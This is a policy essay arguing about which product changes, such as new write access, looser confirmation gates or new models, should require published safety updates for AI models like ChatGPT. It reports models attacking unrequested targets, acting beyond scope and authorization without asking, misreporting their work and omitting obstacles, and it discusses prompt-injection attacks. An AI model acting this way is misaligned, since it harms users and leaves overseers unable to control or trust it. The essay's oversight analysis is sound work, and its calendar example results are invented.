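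Other proposals come from work on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists integration with new tools among the changes that can invalidate earlier evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on AI in robots and other physical systems, warns that a safety claim can lapse when a system gets new tools, users or rules about its authority. It recommends analysing the effect of each safety-relevant change, so a minor one might need only a few targeted tests.

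In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required at an earlier stage, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That requirement wouldn't cover a developer that connected a finished model to a payroll system.

### Why write access is a useful signal

People outside a company can see when its assistant gains write access. If ChatGPT could previously only find calendar events and now offers to create them, a customer can check whether OpenAI has published anything about the change. A customer would find it much harder to tell whether a developer has made a "significant" change or invalidated an internal risk assessment. The signal to look for is the new action, because the permission scope may already have allowed it.

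Write access also lets mistakes and attacks take effect. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation looked for security weaknesses in ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and found two. In some circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The centre's complete attack worked about half the time. Read-only permissions would have given the attacker far fewer ways to act as the user.

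Earlier tests of a read-only feature may also be weak evidence about the risks of write access. Nobody can measure confirmation recall on a feature that never needs to ask for confirmation. A test of whether an assistant finds the right meeting doesn't show whether it will cancel the right one, or whether it will wait for an answer before cancelling.

Dots show how a developer can test a product separately from its model. On the day dots launched, OpenAI added an appendix about them to the GPT-6 Astra system card. OpenAI ran the same model in the software for dots and in Codex to see whether the product made a difference. On a difficult set of workplace tasks, the rate of severe misalignment was 0.84% for dots and slightly higher for Codex.

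A developer could use the same method when an assistant gains write access, by testing the old and new versions on the same tasks. If ChatGPT gained the ability to edit a spreadsheet, for example, the developer wouldn't need to repeat tests of the model's biology knowledge.

### Objections and replies

The rule would apply even to trivial writes, such as saving a draft. Requiring documentation for each new class of write access, rather than for each app, would at least reduce the number of updates. ChatGPT gained four batches of write actions between December 2025 and early April 2026, and the rule would cover two of them: Jira, which was the first to give access to work records, and the Google and Microsoft apps, which were the first to allow changes to mail, calendars and files.

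But if only the first write action in each class counted, a developer whose assistant could already save email drafts could later let it send them without publishing anything more. ChatGPT's ability in April to send from shared Outlook mailboxes would then need no update, even though a mistaken email to a customer matters much more than a mistaken draft. A better rule would also require an update when a new action was harder to undo, or had higher stakes, than those the assistant could already take in that class.

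Read-only features can leak private data, for example through a web address, without triggering the rule. A supporter could fairly reply that the rule need not cover every danger, and that a separate rule could cover features that combine private data with untrusted content, but then write access can't be the only trigger for new documentation.

A developer could also comply by publishing a reassuring document without making the product safer. Even a detailed card can give readers too much confidence. In one test for the Astra card, OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult cybersecurity challenges and planted tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those targets in 55.4% of cases at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did.

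The UK AI Security Institute got a less favourable result later that month. In its simulations, Astra carried out unrequested cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than Sol or GPT-5.5, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). The tests used different targets, so both results could be correct. OpenAI had revised its card on 9 September to warn that finding no failures in a test doesn't show that a model will be reliable elsewhere.

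Publication did help here, because readers could compare OpenAI's result with the institute's. A document that only listed safeguards would have been much less useful. So the rule should require developers to report test results and known failures, though it couldn't force them to fix the problems they reported.

Another objection is that the rule would delay useful features. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* acknowledges that stricter checks before release can cause such delays, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new safety requirements slow down model releases. Writing two pages should take little time if the developer has already done the tests. Otherwise, most of the delay would come from testing whether the feature works safely.

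The cost could still be significant for a small company that adds a calendar tool to another developer's model. The company could cite the model developer's published results where they apply, and test only its own tools and approval settings. The rule would let the company choose those settings and only require it to report how well they worked, so it avoids Anthropic's objection to requiring people to approve every action.

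### GPT-6.1 Astra and old permissions

An assistant can also become riskier when its permissions stay the same but its model changes. GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was intended for ChatGPT and Codex.

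CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain said it also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. It was better than earlier models at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up on a task too easily. Jain described a trade-off between persisting through difficulties and staying within the user's limits.

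Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model could continue a task without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

Suppose OpenAI had released the model into ChatGPT, and a user who had connected their mail and calendar months earlier asked it to rearrange a meeting. The connection and permissions would be the same, so the user would see no new consent screen. But the new model might be more likely to message a client before checking with the user. If only new write access triggered a documentation update, this release would not require one.

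A confirmation gate enforced by software would still stop the message, but one that depended on the model to request confirmation could become less reliable. The new model could also give the user a misleading account of what it had done, making its mistakes harder to notice.

Supporters can reply that other rules cover new models, and that OpenAI already publishes cards for them. OpenAI's own tests also identified the problem before release, without a rule about write access. The reply answers the objection if the write-access rule adds to those requirements, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to judge an assistant by its permissions alone.

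OpenAI released a successor on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Someone who relies on ChatGPT's summary to check 30 changes to a customer database would want to know this, even though the new model has no more access than the old one.

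### Four triggers and five launches

There are at least three alternatives to requiring a documentation update for every new class of write access. A developer could publish an update only when an assistant gains irreversible or high-stakes actions, only when the developer removes or loosens a confirmation gate, or only when a change means the assistant's published test results no longer apply.

The table compares these triggers on four past launches and the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. An update counts as necessary if the change could cause material harm in a way that earlier published results did not measure. These judgements concern what would have been useful to customers, not what OpenAI was required to publish.

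| Launch | Was an update necessary? | Any new class of writes | Irreversible or high-stakes writes | Looser confirmation gate | Test results no longer apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail and Outlook search, August 2025 | Yes | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Jira actions, December 2025 | No | Catches needlessly | Correctly ignores | Correctly ignores | Correctly ignores |
| Google and Microsoft write actions, March 2026 | Yes | Catches | Catches | Misses | Catches |
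| Dots, September 2026 | Yes | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Yes | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| **Total** | **4 necessary** | **1 caught, 3 missed, 1 needless** | **1 caught, 3 missed** | **1 caught, 3 missed** | **4 caught** |

Mail search needed an update because it let ChatGPT read private messages alongside text from strangers. The data theft results OpenAI had published that July covered ChatGPT agent's browser, not ordinary chats. None of the first three triggers applies, because ChatGPT gained no write access and no gate changed.

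For Jira, the user approved each action and colleagues could usually correct a mistaken issue, so a release note was probably enough. This would change if a workflow released software to customers or paid a supplier. The first trigger requires an update in both cases, while the second lets the developer consider what the workflows do.

The Google and Microsoft actions included setting up meetings, and a user couldn't fully take back an invitation sent to the wrong client. The closest published confirmation test covered computer use, not connected apps, so the fourth trigger also applies. The third trigger does not apply, because requiring approval for the new actions did not relax an existing safeguard.

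Dots are the hardest case to classify. According to OpenAI, they use existing model and agent capabilities, so the table doesn't list them as gaining a new class of writes. It lists their confirmation gate as looser because users can let dots take some actions between conversations without asking. But the policy is stricter about dots dealing with outside agents when the user hasn't requested it. If dots were considered a new assistant, their launch would also meet the first two triggers, which would raise each of those totals to two.

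GPT-6.1 Astra would have kept ChatGPT's existing permissions and formal approval rules. Only the fourth trigger covers a model that follows those rules less reliably.

The fourth trigger does best partly because the table's definition of a necessary update is so similar to it. Its weakness in practice is that the developer decides whether old results still apply. OpenAI could argue, for example, that a general prompt injection test was good enough for mail search. A customer who disagreed might not know which internal tests OpenAI had relied on.

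Developers could also interpret the fourth trigger too broadly. No test can cover every version of every connected app, so a cautious company might publish an update each time Jira added a field. The impact analysis in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would help, because the developer would identify which safety claims a change affected and repeat only the relevant tests. For an extra Jira field, it might find that the change affected none of its claims.

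Published results can stop applying even when the developer changes nothing. An outside tester might find a new attack, or users might report that an assistant keeps treating price checks as orders. The first three triggers would not cover such discoveries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends further risk modelling when new risks are found after deployment, and criticises Google DeepMind's framework for not explaining how this would happen.

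A combination of the four triggers would work better than any one alone. New high-stakes writes and looser gates are usually visible to outsiders, so either could automatically require an update. In the table, those two triggers cover dots and the Google and Microsoft actions, but not Jira. A separate requirement for new models would add GPT-6.1 Astra. The fourth trigger could then cover mail search and other less visible changes. If the developer decided such a change didn't need an update, it could publish a short explanation that others could challenge.

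Under this combination, a developer would have to publish a separate update if the assistant could send drafts, but not if it could only save them, because sending is harder to undo. Write access alone would be a reason to review the feature, but not always to publish a new document.

### What to include in a short update

A one- or two-page update could describe the change without repeating the model's full system card. The table gives an example, with invented results, for an imaginary assistant that could previously only read a user's calendar.

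| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Actions added | Create, move and cancel events, and invite guests |
| Grades | Low for creating a private event, medium for moving or cancelling one, high for inviting someone outside the organisation |
| Gates and defaults | Software blocks every invitation until the user approves. The model must ask before cancelling. Creating and moving private events needs no approval. |
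| Confirmation recall | The assistant asked before 388 of 400 cancellations (97.0%). It also asked before 9 of 300 changes that needed no approval. |
| Prompt injection | Three of 200 attacks cancelled a meeting without approval. None sent an invitation. |
| Undo options | The user can restore a cancelled event for 30 days but cannot recall an invitation. |
| Known failures | The assistant sometimes cancels a whole series when the user wants to cancel one meeting. |

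Confidence in the recall score depends on the sample size. The score of 388 out of 400 has a 95% Wilson interval of about 94.8% to 98.3%. Smaller samples can leave much more uncertainty, even when the score is perfect. Dots passed all 17 tests in which their permissions explicitly changed, but the interval for that result still includes failure rates as high as about 18%.

The update should also describe the conditions of each test. In its Astra launch post, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while the system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. The settings may explain the difference, and a reader who saw only one figure might not realise how much the result depended on them.

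OpenAI's tests of Auto-review show how to measure both missed and unnecessary interventions. For dots, OpenAI created 30 examples of disallowed behaviour in each of six categories, then measured how often the reviewing model blocked them. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 ordinary requests from employees to see how often the reviewing model refused them. A developer could test confirmation requests in much the same way, with one set of actions that need approval and another of actions that don't.

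For prompt injection, the developer should state how many attempts attackers had and whether they could change their approach after each failure. Old attacks can become too easy to resist, and OpenAI has stopped using its earlier test of hidden instructions in connectors because recent models do so well on it. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on OpenAI's newer automated tests of instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for Sol. Even that rate could leave some risk for an assistant that reads thousands of messages from strangers.

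OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra is about the right length. It summarizes the main findings in seven points and links to the full card. It includes bad news, such as that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. But it describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injections without giving a rate or the number of attacks. An update about a calendar feature could leave out the sections on cyberattacks and health advice and use the space for those figures.

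The developer could publish the update as an appendix to the model's card, as OpenAI did for dots, and link to it from the screen where users connect their calendar. It should also keep a dated list of changes. Later in September, OpenAI used such a list to disclose that it had corrected some of Astra's health scores because it had set up the test incorrectly. The calendar developer could use one to report that it had fixed the problem with recurring meetings and to give the results of a new test.
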